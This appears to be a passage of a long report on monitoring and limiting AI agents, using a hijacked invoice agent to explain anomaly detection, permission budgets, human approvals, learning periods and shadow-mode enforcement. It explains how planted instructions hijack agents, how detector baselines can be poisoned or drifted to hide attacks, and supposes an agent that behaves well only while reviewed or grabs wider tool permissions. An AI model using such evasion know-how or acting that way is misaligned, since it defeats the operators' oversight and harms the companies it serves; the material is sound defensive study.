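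A poorly organised history can make detection less accurate. When the researchers removed the hierarchy and wrote rules from whole traces, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the clinic agent fell to 42%, compared with 88% for the model alone. In the company's internal security test, the full system caught 132 of 140 attacks on the path of tool calls, but the paper gives no false alarm rate for that test.

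*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task, provides separate evidence that calibrating a detector to a particular kind of work helps. None of five language-model judges had an AUROC above 0.65 on customer service tasks, even with the full task specifications. Simple classifiers calibrated to that kind of work reached 0.83 and ran 3,300 times faster. The false claims were the agents' own failures, though, so the result may not apply to attacks.

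### The dispute over anomaly detection

Security specialists disagree about how useful it is to look for unusual behaviour, even when there is enough history to do so. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. An AI safety researcher argued that anomaly detection is the best available way to find threats that nobody has seen before. A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour that "we never really succeeded at that", and that signatures written by people had worked better.

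The study concludes that anomaly detection is the most practical way to detect rogue AI, though it acknowledges the method's mixed record. That conclusion comes from a chapter with three interviewees, and the engineer was one of four interviewed for another chapter. None of them gave error rates that would settle the matter. The two views are also compatible, since a method can be the only one that can find a new attack and still produce too many false alarms to be useful.

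The safety researcher conceded that a sufficiently advanced AI could make its activity look normal. Another interviewee recommended focusing on whether an agent's outputs are harmful instead of trying to interpret technical traces. Signatures of harmful outputs are more useful against new attacks, because many methods lead to the same harmful result. For example, a thief could hijack the invoice agent with small print, a hidden image or a malicious tool, and a check for payments to anyone outside the supplier register would catch all three.

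## Starting with little authority and widening it

Anomaly detectors, signatures and language-model judges all try to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A company can also accept that it doesn't know how a new agent will behave, and limit how much damage the agent could do. This requires no traces, so it works from the first day. It usually has five parts, which might look like this for the invoice agent:

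- The agent starts with small initial authority. It can read the invoice inbox and look up purchase orders, but it can't pay anyone.
- The owner sets an outer limit. The agent can never edit the supplier register, for example, whatever the task.
- The agent can get temporary extensions, such as permission to schedule payments for the next few minutes.
- A person approves serious actions, such as the first payment to a new account.
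- The company widens the agent's permissions once it has a good record.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that already uses several of these parts. Its agents run scientific computing jobs. They can read data and edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but they need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. The developers would drop an approval requirement only after seeing evidence that the agent can carry out that kind of action reliably without correction.

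### Charging for permissions by the minute

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme for temporarily extending an agent's authority. A program outside the model, called the issuer, grants and withdraws permissions. Any authority beyond the agent's initial authority uses up units for every minute the agent holds it, even if the agent doesn't exercise it. The initial authority uses none.

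The price starts from the power of the permission. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering, which means changing settings or other people's permissions, as 9. The issuer then applies a multiplier that rises as the agent gets closer to a combination the company has forbidden:

multiplier = 1/(1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session would contain after the request. In the researchers' example, the company forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate outside or change something. An attacker who hijacks an agent with all three can make it read secrets and send them out. With one of the three present, *φ* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, *φ* is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. Adding the third would make *φ* 1 and the multiplier infinite, so the issuer refuses the request, however large the agent's budget.

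Each property counts until the session ends. If the agent reads an email and then gives up access to the inbox, the email's text remains in its conversation and can still influence the agent.

Repeated requests also raise the price. In the researchers' example, each earlier request adds up to 25% to the basic price of a new one, even if the issuer refused it, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. The total price per minute is:

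multiplier × sum of (power × surcharge factor) for all the extensions the agent holds

Because the multiplier applies to the whole sum, one risky permission can increase the number of units counted for all the others. An agent therefore can't lower its total by assembling a dangerous combination one small request at a time.

Every extension expires after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. While active, it draws on the agent's budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget would cover ten minutes at the new rate, and it withdraws all extensions if the budget reaches zero. The agent can see the rates and return a permission early to stop using up the budget. If the budget can't cover a permission that the owner's outer limit allows, the request goes to the owner. The owner also hears about permissions the agent repeatedly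 borrows across tasks and can make them permanent.

### One day of the invoice agent

The invoice agent could never finish a normal run under this example's rules. It reads supplier emails, which are untrusted input, and purchase orders, which are sensitive data, so it would already have two of the three properties when it tried to schedule a payment. Scheduling the payment would require the third, which the issuer would refuse.

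Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding the combination can block legitimate work. They suggest that the owner approve each exception, or that a trusted program pass cleaned-up data to a separate session. For the second option, suppose the company divides the work between two agents. One, the reader, handles emails and purchase orders. The other, the payer, handles payments and replies but never sees an email. A small conventional program passes only the order number and the amount from the reader to the payer, which looks up the bank account in the supplier register.

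Four genuine invoices arrive in the morning, and the forged one from the first section arrives after lunch. The table shows the payer's budget through the day, using the settings above.

| Time | What happens | Price per minute | Payer's budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Reader checks four invoices against their purchase orders | None | 600 |
| 10:00–10:05 | Payer borrows "schedule payment", schedules four payments and returns the permission | 9 | 580 |
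| 10:05–10:08 | Payer borrows "send email", confirms the payment dates and returns the permission | 11 | 562 |
| 10:16 | Budget is full again | None | 600 |
| 14:00 | Reader obeys the forged invoice and requests "schedule payment" and "send email"; the issuer refuses both | Refused | 600 |
| 15:00–15:02 | Payer schedules $1,840 for order 2209, to the account ending 3306 | 9 | 592 |

The payer has sensitive data and a way to make changes, so the multiplier is 3. Scheduling payments counts as writing, so it uses 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute. The email permission uses 11 because the payer made another request five minutes earlier. The morning's work uses 78 units in total. Borrowing both permissions for the full 20 minutes would have used at least 360.

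The thief gets nothing, and at worst Norwood Paper receives its money before it has sent an invoice. The forbidden combination stopped the reader, and the payer got the right account from the supplier register, so the prices had nothing to do with this outcome.

### What the budget can limit

The budget is more effective against an attack that needs many permissions. In one of the researchers' examples, a planted instruction makes a coding agent request access to a new private code repository every minute. The charge against the budget rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, and the budget can't cover the ninth repository. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to the other eight. Meanwhile, the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent whose task was to summarise some public comments.

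A payment theft needs only one permission for a few seconds. At 9 units a minute, five seconds of payment permission uses less than one unit. Over an eight-hour day, the payer can use at most 600 units plus 2,400 from refills. Without the surcharge for repeated requests, that would allow more than five hours of payment permission. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that the budget limits how long an agent holds power, not how much harm it does. They recommend forbidding any action that can't be undone, or requiring approval each time.

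The scheme's guarantees also depend on the issuer controlling every route by which the agent can act. If the purchase order tool has its own password for the email system, the reader can send messages without going through the issuer. The guarantees depend just as much on correct labels. If someone labels purchase orders as not sensitive, an agent that reads emails can borrow the payment permission.

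Nobody has tested elastic least privilege. The coding example comes from a short simulation with settings that the researchers chose to make the scheme's behaviour visible, and they describe the scheme's effectiveness as an open question. They trace the idea of charging for risky access to a 2004 proposal to give American intelligence staff a supply of risk tokens to spend on access to documents. Later designs for office workers assumed that people would economise to avoid an audit, but an agent has no fear of audits, so it may ignore the prices.

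### Whether agents choose the smaller permission

Many models use tools with wider permissions than they need when nothing discourages it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with wider ones, and any of the six could complete it. For a question about a meeting, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a wide one could search the user's whole workspace.

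The narrow tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a wide tool before trying all three narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

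Errors made the stronger models less careful too. GPT-5.2 started with a wide tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. A person might reasonably do the same after two failures, and the agents had permission to use all six tools. The study therefore shows that agents will use extra permissions they have been given, but it doesn't show that they will break rules to get more.

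Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but it chose over-privileged tools more often, with the rate rising from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer narrow tools reduced the problem, but less so after errors. Training aimed at this habit worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the same tasks to test whether visible prices change what agents choose.

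A company can remove the wide tools from the agent's list without waiting for that result. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a program that shows an agent a risky tool only when the task requires it and the session contains proof of authorisation from a trusted source. In simulated tests, planted instructions couldn't trigger the hidden tools, and the agents still completed tasks that needed them.

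The protection failed when an attacker could forge the proof by planting text. For the invoice agent, the "schedule payment" action could become available only after the supplier register confirms the account. A line in an email saying the account is confirmed must not count as proof, because the thief could have written it.

### Asking a person to approve

Limited authority is safer only if someone examines the agent's requests for more. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

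Users approved plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, not safety, but they suggest that people will read proposals that are worth reading and don't come too often.

Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

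Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which it released as a preview on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It replaces most of the prompts with the language-model judge described in the previous section. In Anthropic's first tests, the judge rarely blocked harmless calls but missed 17% of the real actions that went beyond what users wanted.

When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Auto mode also suspends any rule the user wrote that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

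Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those in each mode may have been doing different work. The experiment described earlier, in which the judge stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, is stronger evidence. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

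The interruptions also lead to lost work. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested a permission checker made by their own company. An agent tried to install 53 skills, which are packages of instructions for agents, and the checker stopped it 170 times, or about three times per skill. Ordinary shell commands caused 145 of those stops. Letting such commands run would leave about one interruption for every two skills.

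However, a company that exempted ordinary commands to get that saving would let some attacks through. In a separate test, the checker missed all three attacks in which an agent downloads a script with one command and runs it with another, because it treats each command as ordinary.

The invoice agent's company can choose its approvals more easily because it knows which payments are dangerous. Suppose it requires a clerk's approval only for payments to new or changed accounts and payments over $5,000, and one payment in ten meets those conditions. The clerk would then see two or three requests a week. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, finds that people watch agents less closely when they are tired, are short of time or trust the agent. This should be less of a problem with a few informative requests than with hundreds of routine ones.

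### Earning wider permissions

A company will eventually want to drop some approvals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents with a good enough reputation get standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, permissions would depend on the current risk.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes four stages that an agent moves through separately for each skill. It first watches people work, then writes practice drafts, then proposes actions for a person to approve, and finally acts alone. The invoice agent might send replies by itself while still needing approval for payments. After the practice stage, each promotion requires a person's authorisation and a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. The agent is demoted automatically if quality falls.

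Taken literally, the requirement for improvement would hold back the best agents. An agent that needed no corrections three periods ago can't do better now, so it would never qualify. A fixed upper limit on the correction rate would avoid this.

Taneja and Weber also calculate how many approvals in a row an agent should earn before it acts alone. They apply the exact form of the rule of three, with 95% confidence, and let the owner choose a tolerable failure rate for each kind of action. The last column shows how long the invoice agent would take at five runs a day.

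| Tolerable failure rate | Examples | Approvals in a row | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reading files, writing documentation | 29 | 6 |
| 5% | Running ordinary shell commands | 59 | 12 |
| 2% | Changing business logic, adding software dependencies | 149 | 30 |
| None | Using credentials, destroying data | No number is enough | Never |

Their company's own product promotes an agent after ten approvals in a row, for every kind of action that it allows to run unsupervised. Ten approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

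A rejection resets the count, which makes the process longer. Taneja and Weber estimate that an agent that fails 10% of the time, exactly at the limit, needs 202 approvals on average to reach 29 in a row. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 34, so the reset delays a reliable agent very little.

An agent can still make many errors after a justified promotion. If the invoice agent's failure rate is 2%, it will mishandle about 25 of the 1,250 invoices it processes in a year.

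The count also depends on how carefully the reviewer checks, since a clerk who approves everything will give any agent a perfect record. If the clerk notices only a share *c* of the errors, the upper limit that a clean record puts on the error rate is 1/*c* times as high. After 60 approvals in a row, that limit is 4.9% if the clerk notices every error, but 36% if the clerk notices only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional test cases to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. For the invoice agent, these could be payments with a wrong account number, which the company cancels if the clerk approves them.

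### An agent or attacker that waits

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, before and after the company stops checking. But an agent might behave well only while people review its work, and an outsider might wait until the reviews stop. For example, a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox could read the invoice agent's replies for months and send a new account number only after payments start going out within minutes. In both cases the company would see a clean record until then, and 6,000 clean runs would be no more reassuring than 60.

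People can also abuse trust after earning it, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that employees have careers and reputations to protect and face penalties for misconduct. An agent has none of these reasons to behave well after promotion, so the company needs a way to reduce its authority as well as increase it.

The most reliable protection is a limit that doesn't depend on the record. If the invoice agent can pay at most $10,000 a week without review, and real suppliers take four weeks to complain, a thief can take at most $40,000. Requiring a clerk to approve every new account would stop this thief altogether. Taneja and Weber take the same view of the most severe actions, since a clean record doesn't make it possible to undo them.

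Random checks help against repeated theft but not much against a single theft. A clerk who carefully reviews 10% of payments, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of catching one theft and a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten.

Rules for withdrawing authority can also fail if the change is slow. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that gives an agent one of six levels of authority, based on a score that combines trust, stability and risk. The rule raises the level after three good readings in a row and cuts it immediately if the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step.

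When the agent's condition worsened suddenly, it held too much authority for an average of 0.8 of the next 20 steps. When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, that average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9, because the score rarely fell far enough from one reading to the next to trigger a cut. A slower rule that cut authority only after three bad readings in a row did better, at about 10 steps. The obvious fix is to also compare the score with the agent's current level.

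A single score can also hide a failure in one area behind good results in another. *Trust Is Not a Score* tests this with constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. A rule based on a weighted risk score allowed 56 of 63 changes that it should have blocked. Lowering the threshold until any one warning sign could block a change made the rule as good as requiring every check to pass. But both approaches allowed 35 of 79 further bad changes, because none of the checks covered what was wrong. For the invoice agent, a payment to an unregistered account should fail however good the agent's record is, which requires someone to have written a check for it.

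## Learning periods in live use, and attacks during them

Limits on authority reduce the damage a new agent can do while a detector gathers a history. Most early alerts would still be false, because nearly everything the agent does is new to the detector. Several products therefore have a learning period, in which the detector records activity but holds back some or all of its alerts. An attack during this period may go unnoticed and may become part of the baseline.

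### Microsoft's Learning Mode

Microsoft Entra manages sign-ins and permissions for people and software. Its ID Protection feature detects signs that someone has taken over an account, and also covers AI agents with their own Entra identities. In May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections that could mark an agent as risky. Judging by their descriptions, only two depend on the agent's own history.

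| Detection | What triggers it | Needs the agent's history? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent uses something it doesn't usually use | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Yes |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to open something it isn't authorised to use | No |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent acts for a user whose account already looks compromised | No |
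| Confirmed compromised | An administrator reports that someone has taken over the agent | No |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | No |

Microsoft added a Learning Mode on June 17, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily log of edits to the company's documentation. The mode suppresses behavioural alerts for any agent with too little recorded activity, whether the agent is new or has been inactive. A separate detection runs at the same time to catch malicious behaviour early in an agent's life.

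A new agent's protection depends heavily on how long Learning Mode lasts and what the separate detection checks, but the paragraph that introduces Learning Mode doesn't specify either. If that detection relied on failed access attempts and known attack patterns, for example, it would miss an attacker who misused only resources the agent was authorised to use.

The invoice theft is an attack of that kind. Entra can monitor the agent's sign-ins to the email, purchase order and payment systems, but none of the six detections checks which bank account the agent pays. The detections would be more useful if a thief stole the agent's credentials and tried to open the payroll system.

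Microsoft has a good reason to suppress early alerts, because a company can set a policy that makes Entra block risky agents automatically. Microsoft says Entra checks an agent's risk each time the agent requests a token, the temporary credential it needs to use a system. If the invoice agent signed in unusually often at its first month-end, a false alarm could cut it off from the inbox and the payment system. Microsoft advises administrators to start with the policy in report-only mode. Without a blocking policy, a hijacked agent can keep working indefinitely after Entra has flagged it.

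Suppressing alerts after inactivity carries a different risk. If an attacker steals the credentials of an agent that has been idle for months, the attacker's activity is the first that Entra records after the break, and it may produce no behavioural alerts. An administrator can avoid this by disabling idle agents, which blocks all their sign-ins until someone re-enables them.

These detections cover only agents that act autonomously. When an agent works with a user's delegated permissions, Entra attributes risky activity to the user, so that an administrator can deal with one compromised account without stopping the agent for everyone else. If the invoice agent worked through a clerk's account, it might avoid the agent Learning Mode. But Entra would then compare its activity with the clerk's habits, which could also cause false alarms.

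### How long products wait

Microsoft's rules for people are more specific. Its atypical travel detection looks for two sign-ins from places too far apart for the time between them, and has a learning period of 14 days or ten sign-ins, whichever comes first. Another detection looks for unfamiliar locations, devices and browsers. It stays off for at least five days, until the system has enough information about the user, and it may switch off again after a long absence.

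A limit of ten sign-ins could be far too short for an agent. The invoice agent would take two weeks to reach ten if it signed in once each working day, but if it signed in separately for each of its four tool calls, it would reach ten during its third invoice, on the first day. The five-day minimum would stop the learning period from ending that early, although five days could still miss a month-end.

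NabaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, ends the learning period based only on time. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* describes a default period of 24 hours, during which the detector records which tools, files and internet domains the agent uses but raises no alerts. The developers chose 24 hours because most agents follow a daily pattern. They list "Attacks during learning mode" among the things the detector misses. Fixed rules, such as a scan for exposed passwords, work separately from the learned profile.

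The period ends after 24 hours even if the agent has done nothing. If the company created the invoice agent on Friday evening, learning would end on Saturday evening, before the agent had read any invoices. On Monday, its first use of each tool would trigger a low-level alert.

Starting on a working day would help, but the detector might still learn a misleading rate. Five invoices with four calls each make 20 calls in 24 hours, or 0.83 an hour if the average includes idle hours. NabaOS raises an alert when the current hour's count exceeds three times the average. One invoice would bring the count to 4.8 times the average and trigger a medium alert. Two in the same hour would bring it to 9.6 times and trigger a critical alert, which NabaOS treats as grounds for halting the agent.

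Salesforce, which runs agents for many companies, reportedly uses a longer learning period. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an unsigned summary of a talk from March 2026, says the period is typically about 14 days for a new agent. It adds that no published study has established the best length for different agents and workloads.

According to the same summary, Salesforce's detector covers about 1.8 million prompts a day and produces fewer than 30 alerts that need action. Staff can manage that workload, but without a miss rate, the figures don't show that the detector catches most attacks. It also processes activity in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, so even after the learning period, staff would hear about a theft like the one from the invoice agent up to a day late.

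### Alerts from the first day, or two weeks of silence

Suppose the invoice agent's company has 30 suppliers who bill equally often, and its detector raises an alert the first time the agent pays any account. After *n* runs, the expected number of accounts the agent has paid is:

30 × (1 − (29/30)ⁿ)

At five invoices a day, the company can expect these false alarms:

| Week | Total runs by the end of the week | New accounts that week |
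|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17 |
| 2 | 50 | 7 |
| 3 | 75 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 |

If alerts start on the first day, 24 of the first 50 runs will trigger a false alarm. A two-week learning period avoids those alarms, but it also means no one is alerted if the agent pays the account ending in 9051 during that time.

Which choice is better depends on the cost of the checks and the likely loss. Let *q* be the chance that a forged invoice arrives in those two weeks, *c* the chance that a clerk who receives an alert recognises the fraud, and *L* the amount at stake. Early alerts are worth having if:

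*q* × *c* × *L* > cost of checking the alerts

If each check takes five minutes and the clerk's time costs $40 an hour, 24 checks cost $80. If the clerk would recognise half of all forged invoices, early alerts are worthwhile for a single theft of $1,840 when *q* is above about 9%.

However, without early alerts, there may be more than one theft. If the first payment makes the thief's account look normal, the thief could steal again each week until the real supplier complains. Four thefts would cost $7,360, which would make early alerts worthwhile if *q* were above about 2%. For a company with one agent and five invoices a day, two hours of a clerk's time is a small expense compared with that loss.

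The agent's vendor, however, could face about 5,000 alerts a day in the first two weeks if it launched the agent for many new customers at once, with 10,000 runs a day. At five minutes per alert, checking each day's alerts would take more than 400 hours. Security staff may already be used to ignoring such alerts. Capstone Technologies Group's *Enterprise AI Adoption Reshapes SOC Detection for Claude, Codex and Cursor* cites a finding by Intezer, a security company, that 94.1% of alerts about AI agents were noise.

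The invoice company has a third option, which is to delay the payments. If suppliers allow 30 days to pay, the agent can schedule each payment for its due date, so no money will have moved by the end of the two-week learning period. A clerk can then check all the new accounts in one sitting and cancel any suspicious payments. This wouldn't help with an action that takes effect immediately, such as sending a purchase order to a stranger.

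### How an attack becomes part of the baseline

In a poisoning attack, malicious activity enters the data a detector learns from, so that similar activity later looks normal. AgentGuardian's developers assumed this wouldn't happen during their trial run. The assumption is harder to justify in live use, when any outsider can email the invoice agent.

A single poisoned run can hide a later attack. In the ranking method described earlier, a detector set to a 1% false alarm rate needs at least 99 normal runs. Suppose one of its 99 runs is actually the theft, and the thief tries again. If the second theft scores no higher than the first, at least one earlier run scores as high as it does. Its p-value is then at least 2/100, or 2%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the detector won't flag it.

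More history can dilute the poison. If *m* of the *n* recorded runs are attacks that score at least as high as the new one, and no normal run does, the detector can flag the new attack at a threshold of *α* only when:

*n* ≥ (1 + *m*)/*α* − 1

At a 1% threshold, one poisoned run raises the number of runs needed from 99 to 199, which takes the invoice agent 40 working days. Five raise it to 599, or 120 working days, and the thief can keep adding more.

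A detector that only records whether something has happened before is even easier to poison. In NabaOS, using a new tool or file adds it to the agent's profile, even after the learning period. The developers intend this to stop repeated false alarms, but it also stops repeated alerts about attacks. If the invoice agent opened a file it should not read, the detector would raise one alert. If nobody acted on it, the agent could open the file again without raising another.

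Some agents are already compromised on their first day. Suppose the invoice agent's email tool secretly copies every purchase order to an outside address. Every run in the baseline then includes the leak, so collecting more runs makes it look more normal. If the company later replaced the tool with one that doesn't leak, the detector might flag the missing copies. As with the malicious email tool in the vendor example, finding the leak requires a rule or detector that doesn't depend on past traces.

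An attacker who waits until learning has ended doesn't poison anything. If the forged invoice arrives in the third week, the detector may well have seen Norwood Paper's usual account and can flag the new one. The attacker might still benefit from the timing. NabaOS's developers warn that false alarms are inevitable in the first few days after learning ends, and a clerk who has dismissed a dozen alerts that week may dismiss the real one too.

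### Moving a learned average step by step

Many detectors keep learning throughout an agent's life, since suppliers, prices and workloads change. This lets an attacker shift the baseline gradually, without doing anything unusual enough to cause an alert.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this attack in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector they study represents each event as a point and accepts new points within a distance *r* of the centre, which is the average of earlier points. The attacker wants it to accept a point outside that distance. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and can see all its training data, but can only add points, not alter existing ones. An outsider who sends invoices fits the last condition well, but few outsiders would know that much about the detector.

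The natural strategy is to place each new point exactly at distance *r* from the centre, in the direction of the intended attack. The detector accepts the point and includes it in the average, so the centre moves. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, gives the formula for a detector that averages only the latest *n* points:

*c′* = *c* + (*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*n*

Here *c* is the old centre, *c′* is the new one, *x* is the point that enters the average and *x*ᵢ is the one that drops out.

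Suppose Norwood Paper has always charged $1,840, and the detector accepts any invoice within $400 of the average of the last ten, so the most it will accept is $2,240. A dishonest employee at Norwood then starts charging the largest amount the detector will accept each time. The first inflated invoice raises the average by $400/10 = $40, so the next can be for $2,280. After ten such invoices, the average is $2,477 and the detector will accept $2,877. The employee has overcharged the customer by $6,375 in total without triggering an alert.

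The attack would be slower if the detector averaged every invoice it had ever seen instead of the latest ten. After the same ten honest invoices, ten inflated ones would raise the average by $268 instead of $637. But this detector would also adjust more slowly when an honest supplier raised its prices.

Legitimate activity limits the attack too. Suppose the attacker controls a share *f* of the points, and the legitimate ones stay around the original centre. If the centre eventually settles at a distance *D* from where it started, that distance must satisfy:

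*D* = *f*(*D* + *r*), so *D* = *fr*/(1 − *f*)

An attacker who sends one invoice in five can move the centre by at most a quarter of *r*. To move it by the full distance *r*, the attacker must send half of all invoices. These limits assume that the detector keeps accepting legitimate invoices. If it rejects them and leaves them out of the average, the attacker's share of the average grows.

The same limit shows a drawback of more specific baselines. If the company keeps one baseline for all suppliers, Norwood contributes only a small share of the data. A separate baseline for Norwood would detect smaller changes in its prices, but Norwood would supply all the data, so *f* would be 1 and there would be no limit.

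This kind of attack works on quantities such as amounts, rates and times of day. It wouldn't help a thief get a new bank account accepted, because account numbers have no meaningful average. The thief would need the account to enter the baseline, which can happen in a single run.

### Keeping attacks out of the baseline

AgentGuardian suggests discarding rare inputs, but an attacker can get past that by repeating the attack. In the example with 30 suppliers, about nine or ten of the 24 accounts paid in the first two weeks would appear only once. Discarding them all would exclude the account ending 9051, but the others belong to honest suppliers, and each one's next invoice would cause another false alarm.

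Another option is to use a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median (the middle value when the data are in order). If the detector facing Norwood's dishonest employee used the median of the last ten invoices, the first four inflated invoices wouldn't move it at all, though they would raise the average by $186. But the median starts to rise once half the invoices are inflated. After ten inflated invoices, it would have risen by $500, not much better than the average's $637.

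The median therefore protects well against an outsider who sends a minority of the invoices, but poorly against a supplier who sends them all. It also adapts more slowly to honest changes. Suppose Norwood openly raises its price to $2,300, and a clerk approves each invoice that the detector flags. A detector based on the average stops flagging them after two invoices, while one based on the median takes five.

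A company can limit gradual drift more directly by keeping a frozen copy of an early baseline that someone has checked. The detector can adapt as usual, but if Norwood's average moves more than, say, $200 from the frozen figure, a person has to approve the change. In the example, this would stop the inflated invoices after the fifth, when the average has risen by $244. The drawback is that someone will occasionally have to review honest price increases.

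Human review can also clean the data before the detector learns from it. After two weeks, the invoice agent has made about 200 tool calls, and a clerk who had to read them all would soon lose concentration, as Anthropic found users did with Claude Code's permission prompts. A list of the accounts the agent has paid, next to those in the supplier register, is much shorter and contains the information the clerk needs. But review can't remove an attack the clerk doesn't recognise, and the detector may then treat that attack as approved.

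A mistaken review of a flagged agent can weaken Entra's later detection. If an administrator selects "Confirm safe", Entra clears the risk and tries to avoid flagging similar activity in future. "Dismiss risk" also closes the case, but Entra continues to flag similar activity. An administrator who isn't sure should choose "Dismiss risk", despite the extra alerts about harmless activity, because a wrong "Confirm safe" could keep Entra from flagging the attacker's next attempt.

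Fixed rules are the strongest protection against poisoning, as long as nothing the detector learns can override them. The supplier register rule stops the payment to the account ending 9051 even if that account appears a hundred times in the data the detector learned from. A rule that caps each payment at the purchase order total blocks even the first inflated invoice, because the order is still for $1,840.

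A tool call then goes ahead only if both the fixed rules and the learned baseline allow it. Poisoning can make the baseline useless, but it can't permit anything that the rules forbade on the first day. The drawback is that someone has to maintain the supplier register, and an honest supplier who changes banks has to wait until a clerk confirms the new account.

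## Deciding when learned rules can take over, and when to start again

Fixed rules can stop the invoice theft on the first day, but they don't cover everything a hijacked agent might do. The supplier register rule wouldn't stop the agent from browsing purchase orders it has no reason to open. A rule learned from normal traces could, and the company has to decide when to let that rule block calls.

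### Testing a policy without enforcing it

In shadow mode, a policy checks every live tool call and records which ones it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. AppArmor's complain mode works the same way for ordinary programs. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the administrator has to judge when to start enforcing.

For agents, AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that runs one policy in shadow mode while still enforcing the others. It counts "decision flips", requests whose outcome would have changed if the policy had been enforced. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as the main sign that a policy is ready to enforce, because it wouldn't block current traffic.

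AWS also has a switch that puts every policy in shadow mode at once. The invoice company shouldn't use it, because it would also stop the supplier register rule from blocking payments.

The count can mislead if the company writes a learned rule as a permission. In AWS's system, a request needs at least one policy that permits it, and a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Adding a permission therefore never blocks anything. A learned list of permitted accounts would appear harmless no matter how incomplete it was, so the company should write it as a ban on paying any account outside the list.

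A useless policy that allows every payment also produces zero flips, because it never blocks an honest one. The company therefore still needs some forged test calls, as it would after a trial run.

### Setting the limits in advance

People who build a policy usually want to see it in use, so they should set the conditions for enforcing it before they look at the results. Wu (2026) did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* with a detector for plausible but false output from an agent system. The detector doesn't look for attacks, but the same procedure would work for a security policy.

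Before reading the shadow data, Wu set conditions for letting the detector lower quality scores and alert a person. It had to produce no recurring false alarms, take almost nothing off the scores on a day without problems, and either catch a real problem or raise no alarms at all.

On its first live run, the detector wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources. Wu fixed this the same day, and the detector raised no alerts in the next 26 days, or in the 12 days Wu observed after switching it on. Wu had promised in advance not to present a quiet period as success, so the paper reports the detector's live precision as undefined. This caution was justified because the detector's fixed rules had missed all four test cases they weren't designed for.

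Wu also found that turning the switch on would have had no effect, because the program that started the detector never loaded the file containing the setting. After Wu repaired this, the first day's reports still incorrectly showed alerts affecting the scores. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that avoids some of this confusion by showing administrators which version of a policy they have saved and which is in force. A simpler check is to send a forbidden test call after turning the switch on and confirm that it fails.

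The invoice company could use this procedure:

1. Keep the fixed prohibitions in force throughout, and never let a learned rule override them.
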